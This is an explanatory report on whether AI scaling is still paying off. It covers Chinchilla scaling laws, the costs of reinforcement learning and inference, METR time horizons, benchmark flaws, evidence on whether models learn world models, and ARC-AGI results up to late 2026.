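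## What do scaling laws predict, and is scaling still paying off?

Developers use scaling laws, which are formulas that researchers fit to the results of earlier training runs, to estimate how much a model will improve if they spend ten times as much on training. Proofs about what a transformer can compute can't be used to estimate this. The best-known scaling law predicts the loss from pretraining, and the main advice researchers have drawn from it has held up well. But it doesn't cover reinforcement learning or the computation a model uses to answer a question, and much of the progress since 2024 has come from those two.

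### The Chinchilla formula

Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained more than 400 language models at DeepMind, with between 70 million and 16 billion weights. They described the final loss with this formula:

L = E + A/N^a + B/D^b

L is the average loss per token, N is the number of weights and D is the number of training tokens. E is the loss that even a perfect predictor would have, because nobody can be sure how a sentence that begins "My favourite city is" will end. A/N^a is the extra loss from the network's limited size, and B/D^b is the extra loss from limited training data. A and B set the size of these extra losses, and the exponents a and b set how quickly they shrink as N and D grow. The team's estimates were E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, a = 0.34 and b = 0.28.

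For a model with 70 billion weights trained on 1.4 trillion tokens, the formula gives a loss of 1.69 + 0.083 + 0.163, or about 1.94. With ten times as many of each, it gives 1.69 + 0.038 + 0.086, or about 1.81. Training takes roughly 6 × N × D calculations, so the second model needs 100 times as much computation. Another hundredfold increase would bring the loss to about 1.75. Each hundredfold increase roughly halves the distance to E, so it lowers the loss about half as much as the one before.

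A drop in loss from 1.94 to 1.81 means that the probability a model typically gives to the right token rises from 14% to 16%. This small increase compounds with each token, so the larger model would give a typical passage of 100 tokens a probability about 200,000 times the smaller model's.

The formula changed how companies divide computation between model size and training text. In 2020 Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI had advised developers with ten times as much computation to make their models 5.5 times larger but use only 1.8 times as much text. Hoffmann and colleagues concluded that model size and text should grow equally. They tested this by training Chinchilla, the 70-billion-weight model in the example, with the same amount of computation as DeepMind's earlier Gopher, which had 280 billion weights but was trained on only 300 billion tokens. The formula predicts a loss of 1.99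 for Gopher, higher than Chinchilla's, and Chinchilla did beat Gopher on a wide range of tests.

The constants were less reliable than the advice. In *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024), Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues at Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, reconstructed 240 data points from a published chart and fitted the formula again. Their constants are E = 1.817, A = 482, B = 2,085, a = 0.348 and b = 0.366, which give a loss of 1.97 for Chinchilla and 1.89 for the model with ten times as many weights and training tokens. The original fitting program had stopped too early, as Hoffmann's team confirmed, and rounding had made the published numbers worse. With the new constants, the best ratio at Chinchilla's size is about 20 tokens per weight, the same ratio Hoffmann's team had used. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) also found the advice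 robust.

The correction matters more for long-range forecasts. The first set of constants puts Chinchilla's loss 0.25 above the lowest possible value, and the second puts it 0.16 above. Both are careful fits to largely the same experiments, but the second leaves over a third less room for improvement.

Developers also have reasons to depart from the ratio. The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) notes that 20 tokens per weight is best only for reducing training loss on a fixed training budget. A company that expects billions of questions can save money by training a smaller model on more tokens, since a smaller model costs less to run.

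### What the formula leaves out

Nobody can tell from a loss of 1.81 whether a model will be able to debug a program. A model that gets each digit of a ten-digit answer right 80% of the time gets the whole answer right only about 11% of the time, because every digit must be right. At 99% per digit, it gets the whole answer right about 90% of the time. Steady improvement on each digit therefore looks like a sudden new ability when only the whole answer is scored. Genewein and colleagues point to research suggesting that at least some of the reported abrupt jumps are artefacts of this kind of scoring. But someone who needs the whole answer still gets little use from the model before the jump and a lot after it, and the formula doesn't predict when the jump will come.

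Theory gave the formula's general shape, but the exponents, which determine how much more model size and data an improvement requires, had to be measured. Hoffmann and colleagues derived the formula's three parts from standard learning theory, which suggests exponents of about 1/2 in simple cases. With an exponent of 1/2, a tenfold increase in size or data would divide the corresponding penalty by 3.2. With the exponents they measured, it divides the size penalty by 2.2 and the data penalty by 1.9. They also noticed a slight curve where a power law would have given a straight line, so the best balance between size and data may shift in much larger models.

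Eric Michaud and colleagues have proposed that the power law arises because predicting text takes a very large number of separate skills, some needed far more often than others, and a network learns the most common ones first. On this account, a network ten times as large can learn ten times as many skills, but the new ones come up less often, so each reduces the average loss less. If the frequencies of the skills follow a power law, as the frequencies of words roughly do, the loss will too. This would also explain how the total loss can fall smoothly while individual abilities appear suddenly. But the theory assumes a power law in the skills to explain the one in the loss, and it doesn't identify which skill a network will learn next.

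### The supply of human text

If developers ran out of new text at 1.4 trillion tokens, the data penalty in Hoffmann and colleagues' formula would stay at 0.163. Even an infinitely large model could not then get below a loss of 1.85, whereas growing both the model and the data tenfold would lower the loss to 1.81. By one of the team's projections, a model with 1 trillion weights should train on 26.5 trillion tokens and one with 10 trillion weights on 292 trillion. Pablo Villalobos and colleagues estimated in 2024 that all public text written by people comes to about 300 trillion tokens. Genewein and colleagues cite that team's forecast that high-quality text will run out later this decade.

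Developers can reply that the formula describes a single pass over ordinary text, and that they can filter their data better, reuse the best parts, or add images, audio and video. They can also have models generate data by solving problems, writing programs or acting in simulations. Genewein and colleagues think such interaction data may let developers get past the shortage fairly smoothly, but they warn that training on a model's own output can degrade today's systems.

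Models can generate their own training data most reliably where a computer can check the results. A model can write a million programs and keep the ones that pass their tests, which gives it correct examples that no person wrote. It can't do the same for advice on a difficult divorce, because no test separates good advice from bad. The shortage of human text is therefore more likely to hold back some abilities than to stop progress altogether.

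### The cost of reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning needs fewer human examples, but it may take a lot of computation to improve a model. *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?* (2025), by the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord, compares two charts that OpenAI published with o1, its first reasoning model. One chart showed that 100 times as much computation per answer raised the model's score on a mathematics competition from about 20% to 80%. The other showed that 100 times as much reinforcement learning raised it only from about 33% to 66%. Ord calculated that, at that rate, a rise from 20% to 80% would take 10,000 times as much reinforcement learning. A later chart for o3, the next model, supported this estimate. Across o1 and o3, accuracy rose from 26% to 88% as reinforcement learning increased 10,000-fold.

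Ord then estimated how much more computation it would take to match a step such as the one from GPT-3 to GPT-4, for which OpenAI increased pretraining computation about 100 times. Earlier research suggests that a model would need about 1,000 times as much computation per answer for a similar benefit. Reinforcement learning needs twice as many tenfold increases, six instead of three, so Ord estimated that it would need about 1,000,000 times as much computation.

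Companies could afford the early increases in reinforcement learning because they started with very little of it. If it adds 1% to the cost of pretraining, a tenfold increase raises the total cost by only about 9%. Once it costs as much as pretraining, the next tenfold increase makes the total 5.5 times as large. xAI suggested in July 2025 that its Grok 4 had reached that point. Genewein and colleagues report that the later stages of training, which include reinforcement learning, have since begun to match and overtake pretraining in the most advanced models. Ord expected perhaps one or two more cheap increases after GPT-5.

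Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) replies that these estimates are based on limited data. OpenAI removed the numbers from the compute axis of the original o1 charts, each chart has few points, and the slope depends on the algorithm. In one experiment, a newer method gained more than twice as much from each tenfold increase in compute as the method DeepSeek used, though at a much smaller scale than o1. OpenAI also had little reason to make reinforcement learning efficient while it was a small part of the total cost.

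That experiment comes from *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, which used more than 400,000 hours of graphics processor time. Its results follow S-shaped curves, in which performance rises slowly, then quickly, and then levels off. Some training choices change how fast a model approaches its ceiling, and others change the ceiling. This supports Epoch AI's point that a better method can beat Ord's slope. But because the curves level off, spending more on one method can't improve performance on the same set of tasks indefinitely.

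### The cost of using the models

Long chains of thought cost money every time someone uses the model, whereas a company pays for training once. In *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?* (2025), Ord estimated what models cost per hour of work, counting the hours a person would need for the same task. GPT-5 cost about $13 an hour on tasks that take people 45 minutes, but about $120 an hour on two-hour tasks. OpenAI's o3 cost about $350 an hour on the longest tasks it could complete in half of its attempts, compared with about $120 an hour for a human software engineer. Ord warned that his prices for OpenAI's models might be several times too high.

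The Forecasting Research Institute's definition of AGI allows a system to cost up to five times as much as human labour. At $350, o3 cost about three times as much as a person. Since it failed half of these tasks, each success cost almost six times as much as a person, even without counting the cost of finding the failures. By the same calculation, GPT-5 cost only twice as much as a person on two-hour tasks.

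The price of reaching a given benchmark score has also dropped quickly, although much of the progress on benchmarks has required more expensive models (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, *The Price of Progress*, 2025). Epoch AI estimates, very roughly, that the price falls by a factor of five to ten each year. At the faster rate, a task that costs $50,000 today would cost $500 in two years. The savings come from better chips, shorter reasoning, and smaller models trained on the answers of larger ones. Epoch AI adds that these smaller models seem more brittle and may do better on benchmarks than in real use, so the true savings may be smaller.

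Ord and Epoch AI are largely describing different things, since the newest ability can become more expensive each year while last year's becomes cheaper. A high price at launch would then delay widespread use of AGI by a few years, but would not show that the method can't produce AGI. Epoch AI also expects a shortage of computing capacity soon if current trends continue, especially for agents that work through very long texts.

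### The trend to late 2026

A single benchmark is a poor guide to long-term progress because models reach the top score and developers move on to another benchmark. The Epoch Capabilities Index combines many benchmarks. Epoch AI estimates an ability for each model and a difficulty for each benchmark, choosing the values that best fit all the known scores. This lets it compare two models that never took the same test, much as chess ratings compare players who have never played each other.

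According to Epoch AI's published tables, the best score on the index rose from 125.8 for GPT-4 in March 2023 to 150 for GPT-5 in August 2025 and 167 for GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* found that the best score had grown about 90% faster since April 2024 than before, at about 15 points a year. It rose about 16 points a year from GPT-5 to GPT-6 Astra, so this measure showed no sign of a slowdown, although Ilya Sutskever had declared the age of scaling over in November 2025. Epoch AI changed the index's statistical method in November 2026, according to its *Our latest work*, so later scores may not be exactly comparable.

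The steady rise depended on inputs that grew much faster. Genewein and colleagues estimate that effective computation, which combines better chips, higher spending and more efficient algorithms, grows about tenfold a year. If so, the index has gained about 15 points for each tenfold increase, and next year's 15 points will take ten times as much effective computation as this year's. Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing in the third quarter of 2026 and that its spending is growing fourfold each year. More input still brings more ability, but the gains would slow if spending stopped growing so quickly and nothing else made up for it.

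METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems, measures progress by the length of the tasks they can do. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* covers more than a hundred tasks, mostly in software, machine learning and cybersecurity. METR usually pays skilled people to do each task and records how long they take. For each model, it then fits a curve that relates this time to the model's chance of success. The 50% time horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses 50%. This length is the time a person would need, so a model with a two-hour horizon may finish a two-hour task in ten minutes.

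METR's time horizon estimates rose from about 3.5 minutes for GPT-4 to about three and a half hours for GPT-5 and about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026. METR originally found that the horizon doubled about every seven months between 2019 and 2025. METR (2026) re-estimated 14 models on a larger set of tasks and found a doubling time of 89 days since 2024. In March it corrected a statistical mistake that had inflated recent estimates by up to 20%. Later estimates of the doubling time by the UK AI Security Institute (for the 80% horizon) and Anthropic are close to four months. The horizon grows about threefold in a year if it doubles every seven months, and eightfold if it doubles every four.

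METR's tasks have become too easy to measure further progress reliably. When METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview in May 2026, it estimated a horizon of at least 16 hours and warned that anything higher was unreliable. The suite has too few long tasks to distinguish a model that can manage 20 hours from one that can manage 60, so it can't show whether progress has sped up or slowed down since then.

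### Where the gains came from

Companies rarely publish enough to separate the effects of pretraining, reinforcement learning and extra computation when a model is used. Ord made an estimate for one early case by comparing Claude Sonnet 3.6, an ordinary language model, with Sonnet 3.7, a reasoning model that Anthropic probably built from it. When their chains of thought were the same length, the reasoning model was only somewhat better. Most of its advantage came from using chains about 30 times as long.

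Reinforcement learning still matters, because it taught the model to make good use of a longer chain. Epoch AI agrees with Ord that this is its main contribution, and adds that it also lets models do tasks that earlier versions could not have done with any amount of extra time. The two kinds of scaling work together, so dividing the credit between them is partly arbitrary.

Another way to separate the gains is to stop models from writing anything before they answer. *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* did this on 43 benchmarks. GPT-5.5 had a 50% time horizon of about three minutes, meaning it was right half the time on questions that take people that long. This horizon had doubled roughly every year since 2019. Models have therefore kept improving without written steps, though much more slowly than with written steps and tools. The benchmarks differ from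 METR's tasks, so the two studies' time horizons are not directly comparable.

The slower trend is evidence that pretraining still helps, but it doesn't isolate the effect of pretraining, because reinforcement learning also changes the weights. At most, the evidence suggests that larger and better-trained networks have kept improving, and that much of the very rapid growth in task length comes from longer reasoning.

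### Doubts about the measurements

Flawed benchmarks can inflate or depress scores. SWE-bench Verified gives models 500 real software problems to fix and checks each solution with automatic tests. In February 2026 OpenAI published an audit of 138 problems that models often failed. The Decoder reported in *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark that everyone has been competing on* that at least 59.4% of them had faulty tests that rejected correct solutions. These faulty tests, which affect about 82 problems or 16% of the whole benchmark, lower models' scores. OpenAI also found that leading models had been trained on some of the problems, which raises their scores. Epoch AI rated the benchmark "Flawed" in September. Combining many benchmarks in an index reduces the effect of one bad benchmark, but not the effect of a flaw that many share, such as leaked answers.

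Gary Marcus objects that METR's main figure uses a success threshold of only 50%. If a model were equally likely to make a fatal mistake in each minute of a task and completed 16-hour tasks half the time, it would reach 99% reliability only on tasks of about 14 minutes. Reaching 99% reliability on 16-hour tasks would take about six more doublings of task length, or two years at one doubling every four months.

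METR replies that the 50% and 80% horizons have grown at similar rates, and it expects the same at higher levels of reliability. It doesn't report a 99% horizon because measuring one would require many more tasks, and the results would be very sensitive to a few broken ones. If METR is right, models will make the same progress under a stricter standard, only later. But its expectation is untested at 99%, and many jobs need at least that level of reliability.

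Failures are also unevenly spread across tasks. Of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on about a third, and had mixed results on the rest. An employer could learn to give it only the tasks it always completes, but trying again would not help with the ones it always fails.

METR says an eight-hour horizon would not let AI do every job. Its tasks have clear instructions and automatic scoring, while most jobs involve other people and goals that no program can score. The human times come from people new to each task, and an experienced employee would usually be faster. The models performed substantially worse when METR judged their work as a whole instead of by automatic tests.

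In *Where's the 'intelligence explosion'?* (September 2026), the technology writer and investor Ramez Naam looked for signs of faster progress and read OpenAI's results on its own real research tasks as flat. These results are a useful check on the rising curves because a company's everyday research is closer to the work AGI would have to do. But results can stay flat because models have stopped improving or because the remaining tasks depend on something they have not yet learned to do.

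Epoch AI found a similar gap in November 2026, when it gave Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra and four other models real tasks from its own work. None met the standard Epoch sets for its employees, even though two of the six had the highest scores on its capabilities index. Because all six failed, we can't tell from this result how much closer the newest models have come, but even a record score on the index is not yet enough for a model to replace Epoch's staff.

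## Do language models learn how the world works?

A language model has trained on thousands of descriptions of glasses falling off tables. Critics say it has learned how such descriptions usually continue, not how glasses fall. If they are right, it should fail in situations nobody has described.

Brown University's *In lecture at Brown, Yann LeCun discusses a new approach to AI* (2026) quotes LeCun as saying that today's systems are "completely helpless when it comes to the physical world". He thinks they lack a world model, which he defines as a system that predicts the next state of the world from its current state and a possible action. A machine with such a model can compare actions before taking one. Other researchers use the term for video generators and learned simulators, according to *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026), and some use it for any internal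 record of a situation.

### Text and eyesight in bytes

LeCun supports the objection by comparing the amount of data in a model's training text with the amount a young child takes in through sight. In his 2024 interview with Lex Fridman, he estimated that the largest models train on about 10 trillion tokens, roughly all the public text on the internet. At about 2 bytes per token, that is 2 × 10^13 bytes, which a person would need 170,000 years to read at eight hours a day. A four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours, or 58 million seconds, and LeCun estimated that the optic nerves carry about 20 million bytes per second. At that rate, the child has received about 1.2 × 10^15 bytes, nearly 60 times as much as the text.

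The ratio of a child's visual data to a model's training text depends heavily on the assumptions. In talks in 2025, LeCun assumed 30 trillion tokens of 3 bytes each and only 2 million bytes per second for the optic nerves, so the text and the visual data each came to about 10^14 bytes. If all public text comes to 300 trillion tokens, as Villalobos and colleagues estimated, it would contain about eight times as much data as the child had seen.

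Bytes are also a poor measure of how much there is to learn. A child who stares at a wall for a minute learns little more than in the first second. LeCun replies that repetition helps, because a learner can only find structure in data whose parts predict one another. But children who are blind from birth learn that dropped objects fall and that walls block their way without any of the visual data in LeCun's estimate. His stronger point is that people rarely write down what everyone can see. In a talk quoted in Language Log's *AMI not AGI?*, he said he wants machines to learn such things from video. Many leading language models now train on images and video as well as text, so his argument applies less to them than to the text-only models of a few years ago.

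### Pearl's three levels

Judea Pearl, a computer scientist who developed much of the mathematics of cause and effect, has a different reason for doubt. In *The Book of Why* (2018), he and Dana Mackenzie describe a ladder with three rungs. The first, association, is about how likely y is when we observe x, written P(y | x). The second, intervention, is about how likely y would be if someone made x happen, written P(y | do(x)). The third, counterfactuals, is about what would have happened in a particular case if something had been different.

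Suppose half of a hospital's patients are severely ill. Doctors give a drug to 80% of the severe cases and 20% of the mild ones. With the drug, 90% of mild cases and 50% of severe cases recover. Without it, 80% of mild cases and 40% of severe cases recover. The drug helps both groups, but most patients who take it are severely ill, so in the hospital's records only 58% of patients who took the drug recovered, compared with 72% of those who didn't. If doctors gave the drug to everyone, 70% would recover, and if they gave it to no one, 60% would. A program that learned only the association in the records would predict that the drug does harm.

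Even with these correct figures, we can't tell whether the drug would have saved a particular patient who didn't take it. The drug might help 10% of patients and harm none, or help 35% and harm 25%. Either way, the recovery rate would rise by 10 percentage points.

Pearl argued in 2018 that deep learning was stuck on the first rung of his ladder of causation, which is finding associations in data. That is a fair description of a network that learns only from hospital records. But a language model's training text also includes reports of clinical trials and explanations by people who already understood the causes, as Pearl acknowledged in a 2023 interview. A model can therefore give correct causal answers without being able to work out the causes in a new case. Models that act can also learn from their own interventions, for example by changing a line of code and running the tests.

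### A board inside the network

Researchers can study this more exactly in a board game, where they know all the rules. Othello players take turns placing discs on a 64-square board. Each new disc must trap a line of the opponent's discs, which then change colour. In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained a small transformer on 20 million games of random legal moves. Its input was only a list of the squares played, each as an arbitrary symbol, with no board, colours or rules.

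After training, the model's top predicted move was illegal only 0.01% of the time, compared with 93% before training. Memorization could not explain this, because the error rate was still only 0.02% when the team picked one of the four possible opening moves and removed every game that began with it from the training data.

The team then looked for the board inside the model by training a probe, a small separate network that predicts what is on each square from the model's internal numbers. At the best layer, the probe got 1.7% of squares wrong, compared with about 25% when the same method was applied to an untrained model. Next, they altered the internal numbers until the probe's output showed a disc of the opposite colour on one square. The model's predicted moves then fitted the altered board, with an average of 0.12 errors per position, compared with 2.68 if the change had had no effect.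 This worked even for boards that no legal game can produce. The edits are the best evidence in the study because they show that the model's predicted moves depend on its internal information about the board.

The probe was itself a network, so it might have worked out the board from a record of the moves, as *Agentic Large Language Models* cautions. Simpler probes, which only add up the internal numbers with different weights, got more than 20% of squares wrong. *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg, 2023) traced these errors to how the model encodes the board. The model records whether a disc belongs to the player whose turn it is or to the opponent, rather than whether it is black or white, and simple probes can read the board in that form. *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) re-tested the claim that the model tracks the board,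 allowing for how much of the board one can predict without working out any colour changes, and found that the claim held up best for this encoding.

What a model learns also depends on its training games. *From States to Dynamics* (Cao, Hindupur and Ba, 2026) cites evidence that a model trained on championship games can accept a move after one opening and reject it after another, even though both openings lead to the same board. Li and colleagues had only about 110,000 championship games for training, and experts avoid many legal moves, so a model can predict expert play fairly well without tracking the whole board. Cao and colleagues found that even the model trained on random games makes more illegal moves as a game goes on, with the chance of one rising to about 7% near the end.

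### Orbits without gravity

Kepler showed in the 17th century that planets move in ellipses, and Newton later explained why with a law of force:

F = G m₁m₂ / r²

Here m₁ and m₂ are the masses of the sun and the planet, r is the distance between them, and G is a constant. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025), Vafa, Chang and colleagues tested whether a transformer could make the same step. They trained one with 109 million weights to predict the positions of planets in 10 million simulated solar systems, and its predictions were almost perfect.

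They then trained it further to predict the force on each planet, giving it the true force at 1% of the points in our solar system. A model that had learned Newton's mechanics should have needed only a few examples, but its answers for the other points were poor. The team repeated this with thousands of simulated systems and used a program to search for a formula that matched the model's answers. The program found a different wrong formula for each of five samples. One was F ∝ cos(cos(2.19 m₁)), in which distance has no effect. When the team gave a simple method the true masses, positions and velocities, the same search found Newton's law every time.

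The team also ran a small test on three large models of the time, OpenAI's o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Each model received 450 positions of a planet and the force at 10 of them, without being told that these values were forces, and had to predict the values at the remaining positions. Most of the predictions were poor, though all three models could surely have stated Newton's law if asked. This suggests that a model can be trained on text that states a law and still not recognise when the law applies, but the test covered only five solar systems, which is a small sample.

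Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, traced part of the original failure to how the positions were entered. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 intervals, each with its own token. At the start of training, the tokens for neighbouring intervals were no more related than those for distant ones. The transformer learned only a rough map of space, so it lacked the reliable distances needed to calculate gravity. Liu and colleagues instead entered the coordinates as ordinary numbers and added small random errors during training to teach the model to tolerate its own errors.

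Their model found Kepler's solution. With 100 past positions to work from, its internal numbers matched the measurements of the ellipse with a score of 0.998, where 1 is perfect, but matched the force with a score of only about 0.9. When the team let it use only the two latest positions, the score for the force rose to 0.999. Two positions are enough if the model can calculate the acceleration a that gravity causes:

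next position ≈ 2 × current − previous + a × (time step)²

Suppose a planet moves on a circular orbit of radius 1, in units that make its acceleration 1, and the time step is 0.2. If the planet was at (0.980, −0.199) one step ago and is now at (1, 0), gravity contributes (−0.04, 0), and the formula gives its next position as (0.980, 0.199), which is correct to three decimal places.

The model with the longer history made better predictions, because fitting an ellipse to many points reduces the effect of errors. So training that rewards only accurate prediction can lead a model to fit an ellipse rather than learn the law. Liu and colleagues obtained the law by imposing a restriction that suits Newton's physics, but researchers might not know which restriction to impose in a field whose laws are unknown.

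### What a capable agent must contain

Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, took the opposite approach. Instead of looking inside a model, these researchers at Google DeepMind asked what any capable agent must have learned. They assumed a world with a limited number of states, all visible to the agent, and fixed probabilities of moving between them. The agent has to achieve many different goals, each with up to n stages, and its chance of success must be at least 1 − δ times the best possible. They proved that its choices alone reveal the probability P that an action leads from one state to another, with an error of at most

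√(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)))

If P is 0.5 and the agent does at least 80% as well as the best possible agent (δ = 0.2), the error is at most 0.11 for goals with up to 51 stages and at most 0.035 for goals with up to 501.

The proof works by giving an agent choices between goals. For example, a robot might have a button that sometimes opens a door. It can aim for the door to open at most 30 times in 100 presses, or more than 30 times, and a competent robot chooses the likelier goal. If we repeat the choice with other numbers in place of 30, the robot switches goals at about 100 times the probability that a press opens the door. We can therefore estimate that probability from its choices, even if nobody programmed it in. This doesn't work for agents that only pursue goals they must reach with their next action. Richens and colleagues proved that the choices of such agents need not reveal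 anything about these probabilities.

In an experiment with 20 states and 5 actions, researchers recovered accurate models of the environment even from agents that failed completely at some goals. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the proof to agents that observe only part of their world and to less general agents.

The theorem supports LeCun's view that a capable planner needs a world model, but undermines his case against language models. It applies to any design, so a transformer that achieved many different long-term goals would also have to contain a world model. It is unclear whether today's models are reliable enough for the theorem to apply to them outside simple settings. Richens and colleagues also caution that they proved only that the agent's behaviour contains the model, not that the agent uses it to plan.

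### Tracking, predicting and explaining

These results are compatible because a system can keep track of a situation, or predict what will happen next, without having found the simple law behind it. A sailor with a tide table can predict high tide without knowing that the moon's gravity causes the tides. Similarly, an agent could satisfy Richens and colleagues' theorem with a long table of probabilities.

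A model may also record only as much of a situation as its task requires. When Vafa and colleagues trained Othello models to reproduce the board, the models often got squares wrong, but the incorrect board frequently allowed exactly the same next moves as the real one. *Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors* (2026) mentions such findings as evidence that the world model is fragile. Yet a transformer trained on Othello moves still learned a good deal about the board that it could use for another task. Vafa and colleagues found that it learned to identify which colour had more discs with 96% accuracy, compared with 75% for one that started from scratch.

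Newton's law is most useful when conditions change. A planet with two suns doesn't follow a simple ellipse, but the law still applies if we add the two forces. Causal knowledge has a similar advantage. The probabilities in Richens and colleagues' theorem describe what will follow from the agent's own actions, which is one of Pearl's intervention questions. But they don't show which of two things that change together causes the other, and earlier work by Richens and Everitt suggests that an agent needs this causal knowledge to adapt to a changed environment.

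### Tests with images and video

The gap between models and people on physical reasoning appears to be narrowing. On Hendrycks and colleagues' scale, visual processing improved between GPT-4 and GPT-5. QuantiPhy, a test introduced in 2026, contains 3,289 questions about videos, such as how fast an object is falling. Stanford reports that the best model trails people by just over two points. This result is hard to reconcile with the description of models as "completely helpless", although people are not very good at estimating speeds by eye either.

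However, Ehsan Adeli, the QuantiPhy study's senior author, says in Stanford HAI's *AI Can't Do Physics Well and That's a Roadblock to Autonomy* that models seem to rely on memorised facts more than on measuring what they see. A model that recognises a car might give a typical car's speed even when the car is a toy. Relying on memory is harder in Epoch AI's *VPCT*, where models predict, for each of 100 pictures, which bucket a ball above a set of ramps will land in. Three volunteers got every answer right.

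Tests of causal reasoning have a similar problem with shortcuts. *The Abstraction Gap in Vision-Language Causal Reasoning* (2026) describes several that use multiple-choice questions, which a model can sometimes answer by ruling out implausible options. Meta's *Leaderboard* includes a test with pairs of nearly identical videos that have opposite answers, so a model that misses the difference can't get both right. In *CCRV-Bench* (2026), models must explain why an object in a picture is hanging or bent, and predict what would happen if someone intervened.

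Some of these tests appeared only in autumn 2026, so it is too early to compare many generations of models on them. Low scores can also have causes other than poor physical reasoning. In *TriPhysBench* (2026), GPT-5.5 received two frames of video per second. A ball dropped from 1.2 metres lands in about half a second, so its whole fall could happen between two frames.

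## Can these systems solve problems unlike those they were trained on?

In 2019 François Chollet, a software engineer then at Google, published a set of puzzles designed so that any program relying on memory would fail. He argued that a high score on an ordinary test shows little about intelligence, because a developer with enough data can train a system in almost any single skill. He defined intelligence as how efficiently a system learns new skills. The puzzles are now called ARC-AGI, and the ARC Prize Foundation, which he co-founded, has since released two harder versions.

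Cognizant's *Small AI Model Reaches 76% on ARC-AGI 1* (2026) describes the format of ARC-AGI 1 puzzles. Each puzzle has two to six worked examples, each with an input grid and its solution. The grids use ten colours and measure at most 30 by 30 cells. The solver has to guess the rule and apply it to a new grid.

In a simple puzzle of this kind, the first example might start with a red shape of four cells, a green one of six and a blue one of nine, and end with only the blue shape. The rule could be to keep the blue shape. But in the second example, a blue shape of three cells disappears and a yellow one of eight stays, so the rule is probably to keep the largest shape. The largest shape in the new grid might be purple, a colour that appears in neither example. Solving the puzzle requires only knowledge of objects, colours and sizes, and looking up old answers doesn't help because the next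 puzzle has a different rule.

François Chollet did not expect language models to make much progress on problems unlike those they were trained on. Afifi-Sabet (2026), in *Quote of the day by ARC Prize co-founder François Chollet*, recalls his complaint that OpenAI had "set back progress to AGI by five to 10 years" by drawing the industry towards language models.

### How the scores rose

| Test | Date | System | Score |
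|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-1 (2019) | 2020 | GPT-3 | 0% |
| | 2024 | GPT-4o | about 5% |
| | December 2024 | o3, test version | 75.7% to 87.5% |
| | 2026 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 98% |
| ARC-AGI-2 (2025) | March 2025 | Best models at launch | under 5% |
| | Late 2025 | Competition winner | 24% |
| | February 2026 | Gemini 3 Deep Think | 84.6% |
| ARC-AGI-3 (2026) | March 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.5% |
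| | July 2026 | Claude Opus 5 | 30.2% |
| | September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra, standard harness | 62.7% |
| | September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra, provider's harness | 99.9% |

Larger models alone did little to raise scores. OpenAI trained GPT-4o with far more computation than GPT-3, but it scored only about five points higher. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026), a survey, reports that most approaches scored below 20% until 2024. Scores began to climb when developers let a system do more work on each puzzle.

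In the 2024 competition, the leading teams briefly retrained a small model on each new puzzle, using rotated and recoloured copies of the puzzle's examples. The best score was 55.5%, under strict limits on computation. Unlike the present recipe, this method changes a model's weights at the time of use. But OpenAI's o3 later did better with fixed weights, using reinforcement learning and a long chain of thought. It scored 75.7% within ARC Prize's spending limit and 87.5% with 172 times as much computation. OpenAI had trained o3 on part of the public puzzle set, so at least the format was not new to it.

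By 2025 the top systems used what the survey calls refinement loops. A system proposes a rule, often as a short program, runs it on the worked examples and revises it where the output is wrong. The program "keep the blue shape" would fail on the second example above, and the system would use that error to work out what to reconsider.

Some of the rise comes from training on material like the test. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), which introduced the third version, warns that even carefully built fixed puzzles become vulnerable once developers gather training data aimed at them. In 2025, ARC Prize noticed that a Gemini model, given puzzles as grids of numbers alone, referred to the numbers by the colours ARC-AGI assigns to them. Its instructions hadn't mentioned colours, so it had evidently seen a lot of ARC material.

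The Cognizant result is clearer evidence for a similar point, because its transformer has only 75 million weights and had no general training. After about four hours of training and testing on a single graphics processor, it solved about 76% of a public ARC-AGI-1 set, but only about 17% of ARC-AGI-2. A model can therefore learn the kinds of rules that puzzle designers like without being generally intelligent, so a high score on the first version can't by itself establish the general ability that Chollet wanted to measure.

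### Games without instructions

ARC-AGI-3 replaced the puzzles with simple turn-based games. The player gets no instructions and has to find out what each control does, what the goal is and how to reach it. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), the foundation's technical report, lists exploration, planning and memory among the abilities the new format requires.

The score also depends on how many actions a player needs, so a program that wins only after trying everything would score badly. To set a standard, ARC Prize paid about 500 members of the public to play, without selecting for skill at puzzles, and took the median number of actions among those who finished each level.

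According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, Astra beat this standard on 96% of levels with the provider's harness and used about half as many actions as the median person. Before the launch, the foundation predicted that people would remain more efficient than machines. It found instead that once a leading model works out the rules of a game, it plays about as efficiently as a person.

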